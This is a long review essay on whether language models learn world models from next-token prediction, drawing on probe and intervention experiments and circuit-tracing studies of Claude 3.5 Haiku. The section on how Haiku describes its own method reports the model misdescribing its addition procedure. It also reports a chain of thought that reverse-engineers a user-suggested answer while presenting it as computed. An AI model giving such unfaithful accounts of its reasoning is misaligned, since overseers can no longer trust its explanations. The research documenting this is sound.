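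LeCun argues that models trained on text lack experience of the physical world. In 2025 he compared the roughly 10¹⁴ bytes of text used to train a large model with what a four-year-old has seen. The child has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and at 2 million bytes per second, the optic nerves have carried a similar amount of data. He concludes that text is too poor a source for a model to learn how the world behaves. The calculation is a weak argument, because most of what the eye sends is repetitive, and children who are born blind still grow up with normal intelligence. But those children touch things and move around, so their example suggests only that sight is unnecessary, and a body may still be needed.

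Guerzhoy observes that LeCun's argument must be about whether a neural network would learn a world model from text, since a large enough network could represent one. In 2025 Meta released V-JEPA 2, a system of the kind LeCun favours, which learned from over a million hours of video by predicting abstract features of what would happen next. After further training on about 62 hours of robot recordings, it could plan simple movements for a robot arm in laboratories it had not seen. This is evidence that a system can learn something useful for acting from video, though not that it learns as efficiently as a human, since a million hours is about 60 times as long as LeCun's four-year-old has been awake. If LeCun is right, models trained mainly on text will continue to lag in physical tasks, even as they improve at mathematics and programming.

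Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, argued in a September 2025 interview with Patel that language models lack the experience of acting. They learn what people would say, not what will happen if they do something. In his view, a model has no goal in the world during pretraining, so nothing that happens there can show that it chose badly. An animal, by contrast, tries things and learns from the consequences throughout its life. Sutton's 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, a favourite of people who believe in scaling, argued that general methods that use more computing power eventually outperform the alternatives. By the same reasoning, he now expects systems that learn from experience to overtake language models, because experience, unlike human writing, is unlimited.

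Sutton's description fits pretraining well but current systems less well, because developers also train them by reinforcement learning. In April 2025, he and David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, cited a system trained by reinforcement learning on mathematical proofs as an early example of what they called the era of experience. They wanted agents to go much further and learn over months or years from the results of their actions. If they are right, gains from human data will slow down and the largest advances will come from such agents. If those agents begin as pretrained language models, both Sutton and the defenders of scaling will be able to claim some of the credit.

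Learning over months or years is difficult with present methods. Developers normally freeze a model's parameters after training, so the model loses whatever it learns in a conversation unless somebody saves it as text. Simply continuing to train the model on new data tends to damage older skills, because the same parameters store old and new skills. Psychologists described this problem, called catastrophic forgetting, in the 1980s. Patel argued in a 2025 essay that the lack of continual learning is the main reason models are less useful than human employees, who become valuable by building up context and learning from their mistakes. He compared instructing a model to teaching the saxophone by having each new student read notes on what the last one did wrong.

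Written notes can still do more for a model than for a saxophonist, because a model can read thousands of pages in seconds and many jobs depend on facts and procedures that people can write down. If continual learning is essential, a model with fixed parameters and good notes should stop improving at a job long before a capable new employee would, no matter how large the model is. An employer could test this by giving both the same work for six months and comparing their progress.

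## Experiments on small models whose correct answer is known

The mathematical arguments on both sides leave open what a network learns in training. Researchers can investigate this by training a network on data from a process they understand completely, such as a board game or a simulated solar system, and then checking whether the network has recovered that process. They can't do this with ordinary writing, because nobody has a full description of how people produce it.

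### Three ways to test a network

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) includes a very simple process of this kind. A walker starts at the left end of a line of five positions. A text records each step as a move left, a move right or a pause, but not the walker's position. The walker cannot move left from the left end or right from the right end, so tracking its position would help a network predict which steps can come next.

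A researcher can look for the position with a probe, a much simpler model trained to predict it from the network's activations (the numbers its internal units produce). A linear probe can only take a weighted sum of the activations. For quantities such as coordinates, researchers usually score a probe by R², the share of the variation that its predictions account for, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. A high score shows that the activations contain the information, but the network may not be using it. A powerful probe may also compute the position from traces of the moves in the activations, even if the network doesn't.

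An intervention tests whether the network uses the information. The researcher changes the activations so that they represent the right end of the line instead of the middle. If the network then stops predicting moves to the right, it was using that representation to make its predictions.

The third test is about generalisation. The researcher labels each position 0 or 1 at random, trains the network a little further on a few labelled walks (fine-tuning), and has it label new ones. Many different walks end at the same position, and a network that relies on position when it learns a new task should give them all the same label. A network could pass the other two tests and fail this one if it uses position to predict legal steps but relies on something else, such as the last few moves, when it learns a new task.

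### Othello

The best-known experiment of this kind uses the game Othello, in which two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour, so a list of moves doesn't directly show who owns which square. In *Emergent World Representations* (2023), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a transformer on move lists from 20 million games of random legal moves, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board.

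The network's top prediction was an illegal move 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent for an untrained network. To check that it had not memorised games, Li and colleagues picked one of the four possible opening moves, trained another network without the games that began with it, and tested the network on those games. Its error rate was 0.02 per cent.

They then trained probes to read the state of each square from the network's activations. Linear probes misread at least 20 per cent of the squares. A probe that was itself a small neural network misread only 1.7 per cent in the best layer, compared with about 26 per cent when they applied it to an untrained network. Because this more powerful probe might have been working out some of the board itself, they also changed the activations to represent a board with one square altered. In 1,000 test cases, they compared the moves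 the network then predicted with the legal moves on the altered board. The average number of errors per case was about 0.1, compared with more than 2.5 without the intervention. The intervention worked even for boards that no legal game could produce.

Later in 2023, Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg found out why the linear probes had failed. Li and colleagues had trained them to classify each disc as black or white, but the network represented whether the disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. Linear probes for this variable were over 99 per cent accurate, and adding a vector to the activations changed the network's representation of the board. The rules are the same for both colours, so this encoding lets the network use one procedure for both players. This result also shows that a failed probe may only mean that the researcher looked for the wrong variable.

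The network seems to compute the board using many narrow rules for particular situations, where a programmer would write one general rule for flipping discs. Vafa and colleagues cite a 2024 analysis that found these "bags of heuristics". The experiments are still strong evidence against the view that next-token prediction can teach a network only which tokens tend to follow which. For this game, at least, the network learned from prediction to represent a board that never appeared in the text, and it used that representation.

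### Addition as rotation

The Othello experiments showed what the network represented but gave little detail about how it calculated. In 2023, Nanda, Lawrence Chan and colleagues gave a much fuller account of a simpler network. The network learned to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113. Addition on a 12-hour clock works the same way, so 9 + 5 equals 2.

There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 such sums, and the researchers trained the network on 30 per cent of them. After about 1,400 passes through the training set, it had memorised these but still failed on the others. Thousands of passes later, its answers to the unseen sums became almost perfect. Researchers call this delayed generalisation "grokking".

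Nanda and colleagues worked out from the network's parameters and activations how it got the answers. It represents each number a as an angle, wa, where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number. Adding two numbers then amounts to turning through one angle and then the other, and since a full turn ends where it began, multiples of 113 drop out automatically. The network gets the combined angle from the sines and cosines of the separate ones, using identities found in any trigonometry textbook:

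cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)

It then gives each possible answer c a score proportional to cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct. With a single value of k, some wrong answer would always come within 0.002 of that maximum. The network therefore adds up the scores for five values of k. The closest wrong answer is different for each k, so the correct answer ends up with a clearly higher total than any other.

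When the researchers removed these five frequencies from the network's output, it could no longer do the sums, but removing all the others did not hurt its performance. In Machamer, Darden and Craver's terms, this account is close to a how-actually explanation, because it identifies the parts and what each does, and interventions support it.

The result also supports Branwen's account of how arithmetic displaces memorising. The rotation method had been growing inside the network well before its answers to unseen sums improved. But once the network had memorised the training sums, the cross-entropy loss did little to change it further. Nanda and colleagues attributed the change largely to weight decay, which continually shrinks the parameters and so favours solutions that need less total weight.

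Later in 2023, Ziqian Zhong and colleagues reported in *The Clock and the Pizza* that modest changes to the network's design could lead it to learn a different procedure that also gave correct answers. Equal performance alone is therefore not enough to establish the convergence claim.

### Beliefs about hidden states

In both of these cases, researchers found the structure by looking for it after training. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, started with a theory and predicted the structure in advance. (The residual stream is the list of numbers that a transformer keeps for each token and updates at every layer.)

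They used hidden Markov models, which are sources that move at random between hidden states and emit a token at each move. An observer who sees only the tokens cannot be sure of the current state. The best they can do is keep a probability for each state, which Shai and colleagues call a belief state, and update it after each token x:

new η = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / sum of the entries of ηT⁽ˣ⁾

Here η is the list of probabilities, and T⁽ˣ⁾ is a table that gives, for each pair of states, the probability of emitting x while moving from the first to the second. The observer needs only the belief state to predict future symbols, because the probability of any future sequence is a weighted sum of the belief state's entries, with weights fixed for that sequence (*Transformers learn factored representations*, 2026).

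One of their examples has three states and endlessly repeats a pattern of 0, then 1, then a random digit. Suppose an observer joins at an unknown point and sees "01". These must be the fixed 0 and the fixed 1, so the next digit is random. If the observer sees "10" instead, the next digit is equally likely to be the fixed 0 or the fixed 1. The chance of a 0 is one half in both cases, but the belief states differ. If a 0 comes next, the digit after "010" must be 0, while the digit after "100" must be 1.

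It was risky to predict that a transformer would keep such cases apart, because training scores a network only on the next token, and the two cases have the same next-token probabilities. A network that reads one token at a time and cannot look back would have to remember the difference to predict later tokens. A transformer can look back at all the earlier text, so it could ignore the difference until it mattered. Shai and colleagues acknowledge that the theory's implications are much less obvious for transformers, and they mention a hand-built transformer that solved one of their tasks perfectly without representing the beliefs in linear form.

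Their most striking prediction was for another process with three states, called Mess3, in which each state usually emits its own letter, A, B or C. An observer starts with a belief of one third in each state. After an A, the update rule gives 85 per cent for the first state and 7.5 for each of the others. After AB, the beliefs are about 36, 59 and 5 per cent, and after BA they are 59, 36 and 5. We can plot each belief state as a point in a triangle whose corners each represent certainty about one state. Each letter squeezes the whole triangle into a smaller region, and repeating this produces a fractal, a pattern that contains smaller copies of itself.

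The researchers trained a small transformer on strings of ten letters, then used linear regression to find the projection of its activations that best matched the predicted points. The projected activations formed the fractal. The projection had only 195 parameters, too few to fit the points for all 88,572 strings of up to ten letters independently. When the researchers shuffled which belief went with which string, the regression put every point near the centre of the triangle.

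The picture is weaker evidence than it seems, because any network that predicts Mess3 well has to produce the same fractal. The probability that the next letter is A is 0.114 plus 0.659 times the belief in the first state, and the other letters follow the same rule, so the next-letter probabilities form a smaller copy of the fractal. Better evidence comes from another process, with five states and 36 belief states, many of which have the same next-token probabilities. Distances in the network matched distances between belief states with an R² of 0.95, but matched distances between next-token probabilities with an R² of only 0.31. However, the whole pattern appeared only when the researchers combined the activations from all the layers, which also gave the regression more inputs.

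Shai and colleagues did not test whether their networks used the beliefs. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (Balcells, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested this in existing language models. The researchers gave four open models, the largest with 9 billion parameters, prompts of 20,000 letters generated by 40 hidden Markov models. They had designed 30 of these hidden Markov models for the study, so the language models had probably not been trained on them and had to infer each one from the prompt. Linear probes recovered the beliefs with a peak R² between 0.83 and 0.99. Replacing the represented belief with another shifted the predictions towards those the new belief implied, but inserting a random belief did not have this effect.

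There are several reasons to be cautious about these results. Balcells and colleagues chose sources that the models could predict well. For most of these sources, the largest model's final predictions were about as accurate as those of a method that uses only the last three to five letters. Probes also scored surprisingly well on sequences in which each letter depended on at most the one before, so a high R² is not due entirely to the tracking of hidden states. Because beliefs determine next-token probabilities, changing a belief also changes those probabilities, so it is hard to tell which change affected the output. The researchers could change beliefs without changing these probabilities, but whether this affected later predictions remains unresolved.

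*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) used text closer to ordinary language. A language model wrote documents under the influence of a hidden variable with eight possible values, and a second model was trained on those documents. A linear regression could recover the second model's beliefs about the variable, although they were noisier than an ideal observer's. Together, these results make it plausible that large models represent uncertainty about hidden causes, at least when there are few such causes.

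### Planets without Newton

Vafa and colleagues asked the harder question of whether a network that predicts well will also apply the underlying laws to new problems. In the early 17th century, Johannes Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses and could predict them very accurately. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravity that also explains falling apples and the tides.

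The researchers trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems, written as lists of coordinates. It predicted the planets' positions in new solar systems with an R² above 0.9999.

The researchers then tested the network's inductive bias with what they call an inductive bias probe, a systematic version of the generalisation test. In Newton's mechanics, the masses, relative positions and relative velocities make up the state, which determines a planet's path. The researchers made 100 small datasets whose answers were simple functions of the state, fine-tuned a separate copy of the network on each, and looked at how the copies extrapolated to other orbits. Many functions fit a few examples, so no single extrapolation is correct. But if the network relies on the state, each copy should give similar answers for orbits in similar states. Instead, the copies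 often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for very similar ones.

In another test, they fine-tuned the network to predict the force of gravity, which is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. They then had a program search for the formula that best described the network's predictions. The search returned a different nonsensical formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One was cos(cos(2.19·m₁)), which does not include distance. The same search found Newton's law every time when it was run on the predictions of a very simple method that received the true state and copied its answers from the two most similar examples.

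A planet's mass has almost no effect on its own orbit, but the network did not need to infer the mass from coordinates alone, because the researchers had included two correct force values from every test orbit in the fine-tuning data. Masses do not change during an orbit, so the network mainly had to work out how the force varied with distance.

The Othello results in the same paper are more mixed. The researchers gave boards random labels, fine-tuned networks on 100 examples and scored them in two ways. On both scores, 1 is perfect and 0 is the result for a network that ignores the board. The first score measures whether a network gives the same label to different lists of moves that lead to the same board. A transformer trained on Othello games scored 0.70, almost the same as one with no training before the labelling task. The second score measures whether a network treats different boards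 differently. The transformer trained on Othello games did worse on this, scoring 0.62 against 0.84 for the other. It was especially likely to give the same label to different boards that allow the same next moves, so it seems to have grouped boards partly by what mattered for predicting the next token.

Training on games helped a great deal, however, when the new task was a natural question about the board. The trained transformer judged which colour had more discs with 96 per cent accuracy, compared with 75 per cent for the untrained one. This fits Li's and Nanda's finding that the network represents the board square by square, which is useful for counting discs but less useful for learning arbitrary labels for whole boards. The random-label test alone would therefore underestimate what the network can reuse.

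### Kepler's method and Newton's

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, looked for the cause of the failure with orbits. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate token. At the start of training, the network has no information that bin 3,000 is next to bin 3,001. Liu and colleagues probed the trained network for the positions of the bins and got an R² of only about 0.86, which left circular orbits badly blurred. A network that cannot locate a planet precisely will have trouble computing its distance from the sun, and even more trouble computing the force.

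The researchers trained new transformers on continuous coordinates and added noise to the inputs so that the networks would learn to recover from small errors. What probes could read from a network depended on how many earlier positions it received. With 100 positions, probes could read the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly (an R² of about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). With only two, they could read the force better than the dimensions, and the R² for the force rose to about 0.999.

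There is a simple reason for this. Over a short time step Δt,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt²

A network given only two positions has to calculate something close to the acceleration, which is proportional to the force in these simulations. A network given a longer history can fit an ellipse to the past positions and follow it to make predictions. Fitting an ellipse also gave better predictions because it averages out noise, and networks given more history made smaller errors. Training for accuracy alone would therefore favour Kepler's method of fitting ellipses over Newton's method of calculating forces.

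The study shows that transformers can represent Newtonian forces, but the researchers knew which law they wanted and restricted the network accordingly. They also relied on linear probes and did not repeat the generalisation test, so we don't know whether their Newtonian network would apply the law to a new problem. Their simulations were simpler too, with a star of the same mass in every system.

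### One picture, two networks

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) shows how different two networks with the same behaviour can be internally. Each network draws a single picture by taking the coordinates of a pixel and returning the pixel's colour. The picture therefore shows all of the network's behaviour, and the researchers can also draw the activity of each internal unit as a picture.

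One network that draws a skull came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures by choosing the ones they liked from random variations. Kumar and colleagues trained a second network, with the same layout but random starting parameters, to copy the skull in the usual way. The two networks produce pictures that look identical.

In the Picbreeder network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers, and separate units correspond to features such as the eyes and mouth. Changing one parameter might make the mouth taller or close an eye. In the trained copy, the units show a disorderly patchwork with no symmetry until the final layer, and changing a parameter distorts the skull. Kumar and colleagues call this a fractured entangled representation, fractured because the network stores one idea in several unconnected pieces, and entangled because things that should be independent affect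 each other. They suspect that large models have the same problem and that it harms their ability to generalise, create and keep learning.

The skull is excellent evidence that correct behaviour doesn't guarantee good internal organisation, but much weaker evidence about large language models. The copy trained on every pixel of one picture, so it never had to generalise, and nothing rewarded it for using one rule for both halves of the face. The modular addition network, by contrast, trained on less than a third of the sums, with weight decay, and found a compact rule. Picbreeder's users may also have favoured networks that varied in sensible ways, because they kept choosing among variations.

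Kumar and colleagues' first example from a language model is GPT-3, which correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three attempts, but gave 10 for 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese every time. Its answer depended on the objects being counted, which should not matter. This is only one pair of questions to a model from 2020. Kumar and colleagues accept that such failures become harder to find in larger models, but argue that the fractures may remain underneath. That is possible, but it makes the hypothesis harder to test from behaviour.

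### Knowing the state without the law

The favourable and unfavourable results are compatible because a network can recover the state of a process without recovering the law behind it in a form it can use elsewhere. Predicting an Othello game requires a good deal of information about the current board, and predicting an orbit requires the planet's position and velocity. Training for low loss therefore favours networks that represent this information. But a network can achieve low loss without calculating the next state by one general rule, as long as a collection of narrow rules or a fitted curve gives the same predictions.

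If a spacecraft fires its engine, its previous ellipse no longer predicts its path, but Newton's law still does once we include the new force. For a network trained only on undisturbed orbits, being able to handle such changes does not improve its training performance. The theorem by Richens and colleagues has a similar limit, since an agent can encode the right probabilities for each next state without any compact explanation of them.

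These results count against the strongest claims on both sides. Learning to predict the next token can lead a network to represent the hidden reality behind its data, so the training task alone is no reason to deny that a language model does this. But a network can also predict extremely well without learning the underlying law, so a language model's good predictions don't prove that it has learned the laws behind what people write about. This second point matters most to the sufficiency claim under Chollet's definition of intelligence, which is based on how efficiently a system learns new skills.

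It is hard to say how often either outcome occurs in large models. Small networks usually train on far more data relative to the size of their problem. Shai and colleagues trained theirs on at least 64 million strings, although only 59,049 ten-letter strings are possible. Many facts appear only a few times in a language model's training data. The processes Shai and colleagues used also had at most five hidden states. They point out that for a realistic board game or natural language, a full belief state would have more dimensions than the network can hold. A large model would have to compress it, and the theory does not yet specify what information would be kept.

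The failures may not carry over to language models either. The orbit network was trained only on orbits, so it had no second problem on which a general law of gravity would have helped. A language model is trained on text about tides, satellites and falling objects, and on Newton's law itself. Vafa and colleagues did test three language models from 2025, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each one a planet's coordinates and a few force values without saying that the values were forces. Most of the predictions were poor. But the test covered only five solar systems, and those models are now more than a year old, so it is weak evidence about how current models use the physics in their training data.

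Researchers could judge all these networks because they already knew the right answer. Nobody has a list of the variables to look for in a language model, so a failed search there is weaker evidence that the model lacks something.

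## What has been found inside large language models

Researchers who study a large language model have no known answer to check against, so they have to discover both what the model represents and how it uses those representations. Much of the most detailed work comes from Anthropic, whose researchers examined Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model released in October 2024.

### How researchers trace a computation

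A single unit in a language model usually responds to several unrelated things, probably because the model represents more concepts than it has units. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) address this by building a replacement model. They train new units, called features, to reproduce the output of the layers that process each token separately, and penalise the use of many features at once. The largest replacement for Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on an average token. With so few active, researchers can often tell what a feature represents from the passages that activate it.

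For a given prompt, the researchers calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the output. They drop the minor contributions and group features with similar roles by hand, which leaves a diagram of the computation. The diagram describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about the original. To test it, they change the activity of the features in the original model and check whether the output changes as the diagram predicts.

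*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces how Haiku answers "Austin" when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the paper's diagram of the computation, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, which combine with "capital" features to promote "Austin". When the researchers replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the answer depends on a representation of the state, and not only on a memorised sentence. The diagram also shows a direct connection from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the model was using a shortcut as well as the two-step inference.

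### Adding 36 and 59

When Haiku adds 36 and 59, it works out the last digit and the rough size of the answer separately. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a feature for that pair, which promotes answers ending in 5. Meanwhile, features for "about 36" and "about 60" activate one for a sum near 92. Together, these results give 95, the number ending in 5 that is nearest to 92.

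The pair feature works like an entry in an addition table. Ameisen and colleagues explain why the model needs such entries as an intermediate step between the digits and their sum. A feature adds up its inputs and becomes active if the total is high enough. A feature that took the two digits directly and was active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 would also have to be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, because the second pair of sums has the same inputs as the first pair and therefore the same combined total.

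When the researchers suppressed the "ends in 6" features, the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 while keeping its estimate of the answer's size. This result fits the diagram closely. When they suppressed the "ends in 9" features, however, it answered 91, while the same reasoning predicts 92. The diagram gets the structure right but does not predict every result.

The pair feature is also active in text that contains no visible sum. Lindsey and colleagues found it in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the next token was the year. The journal published its first volume in 1960, so a volume's year is 1959 plus its number, which gives 1995 for volume 36. Replacing the feature with the one for 9 + 9 changed the prediction to 1998. The compression argument left open whether a model would treat sums in different kinds of text as one pattern, but Haiku does so in at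 least this case.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, started from how models represent numbers. They studied three open models with between 6 and 8 billion parameters, and found that each represents a number a approximately as a mixture of

a, cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

The cosines and sines place the number on four circles, and the plain a stretches them into a kind of helix. The models can then add numbers by adding angles, like the small network that learned addition with remainders. On the circle for T = 10, 36 is at 0.6 of a turn and 59 is at 0.9. Together they make one and a half turns, which ends at the position for 5. On the circle for T = 100, 0.36 and 0.59 of a turn add up to 0.95, the position for 95. Neighbouring numbers are only 3.6 degrees apart on this circle, so a little noise could turn 95 into 94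 or 96, but neighbouring numbers are 36 degrees apart on the circle for T = 10.

To test whether one of the models, GPT-J, uses this helix, the researchers ran the model on a sum, replaced its activations for the first number with those for a different number, and measured how much the score of the new correct answer rose. Real activations raised it by 8.34. Activations rebuilt from the helix alone raised it by 7.21, or 86 per cent as much, while those rebuilt from a polynomial with as many terms raised it by only 3.09. The helix did less well on some other tasks, such as multiplying by 1.5, so the models probably represent more about numbers than the helix captures.

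Kantamneni and Tegmark also worked out where in GPT-J the steps happen. Layers 9 to 14 mostly copy the two helices to the last token, layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and the remaining layers turn it into an answer. They could not isolate how layers 14 to 18 build the new helix, though they suspect these layers use trigonometric identities. In Machamer, Darden and Craver's terms, they know the entities before and after this step but not the activity that connects them.

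### Heuristics and algorithms

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin and colleagues argued that language models add using a "bag of heuristics", many narrow rules that individual neurons carry out, rather than a single algorithm. The features in Haiku fit this description. Ameisen and colleagues found that almost none of these features represent the complete answer before the last layers, and that the model combines several partial answers along the way.

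They also think the heuristics and the helix may partly describe the same computation, with the large circle corresponding to the rough estimate and the smaller circles to the exact digits. However, some important features in Haiku, such as one for numbers that begin with 95, do not correspond to positions on any of the circles.

People's mental arithmetic also mixes rules and memorised facts. The method taught in schools is an algorithm, even though it relies on a memorised table of one-digit sums as well as a rule for carrying. Someone adding 36 and 59 in a hurry might instead add 60 to 36 and take away 1, or estimate the answer and check the last digit.

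Separate parts can make up an algorithm if combining them reliably gives the right answer. Haiku's two paths can do this, even though neither would be enough alone. Different numbers with the same last digit are at least ten apart, so an exact last digit and an estimate that is off by less than 5 always determine the sum. An algorithm can still fail if the model carries it out imprecisely. GPT-J correctly added two numbers below 100 only 80.5 per cent of the time, compared with 98 per cent for Llama 3.1.

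The great advantage of the school method is that it works for numbers of any length. Estimating the sum of two twenty-digit numbers to within 5 is almost as hard as adding them. The tests used numbers below 100, so they cannot show whether the models' methods work for larger numbers. A model can also write out the school method in a chain of thought, so it may have one procedure for immediate answers and another for answers it works out in writing.

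### How Haiku describes its own method

When Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku how it had got 95, it replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. But when they traced how it had produced the answer in that conversation, they found the same features as before. They attribute the mismatch to training. The model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but learned to add because correct answers lowered its loss, so its explanation need not match its method.

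On Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander compares this kind of ignorance with people's ignorance of their own brains. His example is the cells that track a person's location using a high-dimensional doughnut-shaped structure, which nobody notices while walking around. The comparison works well for the helix, but less well for Haiku's account of carrying, which described a different procedure from the one Haiku had used and didn't just miss a low-level detail. A person who knew the answer at once might make the same mistake if asked to justify it.

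A more worrying mismatch occurred in a chain of thought. Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku a problem that involved multiplying the cosine of 23,423 by 5, and told it that someone had got 4 as the answer. Haiku cannot calculate that cosine directly. It wrote that the cosine was about 0.8, and the diagram shows that it got this figure by dividing 4 by 5. When the researchers suggested other answers, its written reasoning arrived at those instead. When the problem required the square root of 0.64, which Haiku can calculate, it gave the correct result whatever they suggested. The researchers describe the cosine example as somewhat artificial, but it shows that a convincing chain of thought may not describe how the model reached its answer.

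### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

Lindsey and colleagues gave the language model Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it completed the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They found that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active on the line-break token, before the model had written any of the second line. They had expected the model, which writes one token at a time, to look for a rhyme only when it reached the end of the line.

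When the model writes a line to rhyme with "grab it", features for that ending sound activate features for two candidate words, "rabbit" and "habit". The "rabbit" features make "rabbit" more probable as the last word. In the middle of the line, they also activate features for comparisons, which make the word "like" more probable.

Suppressing the "rabbit" features led the model to write a different line that ended in "habit". Injecting a feature for "green" produced lines ending in "green", and the model structured the sentences to fit. These interventions had an effect only when applied at the line break. In a random sample of 25 poems, the model ended its line with the injected word in 70 per cent of cases. One of the lines listed as a success for "rabbit" ends in "hare", which suggests that the feature represents the animal as well as the word.

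Training on next-token prediction could plausibly favour this kind of planning. People who write rhyming verse often choose the rhyme before the rest of the line, so guessing their choice early makes the words in between easier to predict. But the researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, so either the method missed some or the model does not always plan. Choosing a rhyme a few words ahead is also much simpler than planning a project, where the steps depend on results not yet known.

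### Finding the end of a line

The line-break study that Alexander cites is the most detailed of the three cases. Source code, old emails and court rulings often have lines of limited width, so a model that can tell when a line is full predicts such text better. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2026) found that Haiku could do this for widths from 15 to 150 characters, usually by the third line.

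In one example, the limit is about 50 characters per line and the current line has 42. The word "tin" would fit, but "aluminum" followed by a full stop would not. The model has to work this out from tokens, which do not include their length in characters.

The model first counts characters with attention heads, components that copy information from one token to another. Each counting head roughly multiplies the number of tokens since the last line break by the average token length, about four characters, then corrects for tokens longer or shorter than average. The five most important heads in the first layer together predict the count with an R² of 0.93. Adding heads from the next layer raises this to 0.97.

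The model represents this count on the curve in six dimensions that Alexander describes. On a straight line, it would have to use very large values or place neighbouring counts too close together to tell apart. Giving each count its own dimension would take 150 dimensions. The curve keeps neighbouring counts distinct with far fewer dimensions.

The model represents the width of earlier lines on a similar curve. Other attention heads rotate the two curves so that they line up when the character count is slightly below the line width, which signals that the line is nearly full. One of these heads gives about the same output with 5 characters left as with 17, so the model combines several heads that respond most strongly at different distances from the end.

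Finally, the model compares the remaining space with the length of the next word. It represents these two lengths in nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from those that do not. On real text, such a boundary scored 0.91 at predicting line breaks, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

Removing the six dimensions increased the loss substantially only where the next token was a line break. Replacing the representation of one count with that of another changed whether the model started a new line. The researchers also used the mechanism to find a new way to make the model fail. They had noticed that some counting heads respond to "@@", which marks positions in records of code changes, so they inserted it into ordinary prose without changing the length of the line. This disrupted the prediction of the line break. Of the 180 character pairs they tested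 this way, most had only a moderate effect, and the few that were very disruptive were mostly symbols used in code.

The study also shows how easily a probe can mislead. A linear probe recovered the character count with an R² of 0.985, but this does not by itself show that the model stores the count along a straight line. The researchers had begun with probes and made little progress because, as in the first Othello study, they were looking for the wrong quantities. They still do not know how the model combines the widths of several earlier lines, or how it handles words made of several tokens.

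### How much the tracing leaves out

Lindsey and colleagues report that their diagrams gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases are successes, and even in those, the researchers say they captured only a small fraction of the mechanisms. Haiku is two years old, so newer models may work differently.

The replacement model is an imperfect copy. Ameisen and colleagues tested one on a small 18-layer model, leaving out tokens that the original predicted wrongly or with high confidence. The replacement's most likely next token matched the original's in 50 per cent of the remaining cases. The best replacement for Haiku had a reconstruction error of about 22 per cent. When the researchers study a particular prompt, they add the missing part back as an error term so that the output matches exactly, but nobody can interpret what that term contains.

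They also copy the attention patterns from the original model, so the diagrams show what information moves from one token to another, but not why. In the cosine example, they did not show why Haiku used the suggested answer at all. The line-break study filled this gap for its own task by analysing the attention heads directly.

Checking whether the replacement model and the original respond the same way to interventions is a stricter test than checking whether their outputs match, but their responses diverge further with each layer.

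More than one explanation may also fit the same evidence. Sometimes the explanations are compatible. Gurnee and colleagues can describe the character count as ten features that are each active over a range of counts, or as a position on a curve, and both descriptions imply the same thing about what the model does. The explanations of addition, however, may conflict. If the model adds using the pair features, suppressing one should affect only additions of numbers with those last digits. If the model rotates a helix, there may be no component whose removal has such a narrow effect.

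The two groups examined different models, so both could be right. Kantamneni and Tegmark also suggest that the method they identified may be one of several that a model uses together, and they found weaker evidence for it in Llama 3.1 than in the other two models.

### From finished circuits to scaling

Researchers can now explain in some detail how particular models add small numbers, choose a rhyme and decide where to break a line. These explanations show how a next-token predictor could have such abilities. But all three describe a model after training. They do not show how training turned random parameters into these circuits, as Nanda and colleagues did for their small network. *Beyond the Black Box* (Gan, Ren and colleagues, 2026), a survey of theories about language models, lists the origins of new abilities in large models among the unsolved problems.

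Lindsey and colleagues compared the features active on the same paragraphs in English, French and Chinese. Haiku used the same features across languages more often than a smaller model did. This is consistent with larger models forming more general representations, but the study compared only two models.

T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) tested line breaking in several families of open models. Within the Pythia family, accuracy rose from 36 per cent at 160 million parameters to 64 per cent at 410 million. But the much larger GPT-2-XL reached only 20 per cent. T-Tech suggests that training data explains the difference, because some models were trained on more text with lines of fixed width. The families differ in other ways too, and T-Tech did not train new models to test the idea.

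If this is correct, making a model larger adds an ability only when that ability improves its predictions of the training data. Anyone forecasting that further scaling will produce general intelligence would then have to identify the missing abilities and explain why better predictions require them. Knowing how Haiku breaks a line, for example, does not show whether a larger model will learn to design an experiment.

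## Whether language models come to work like human brains

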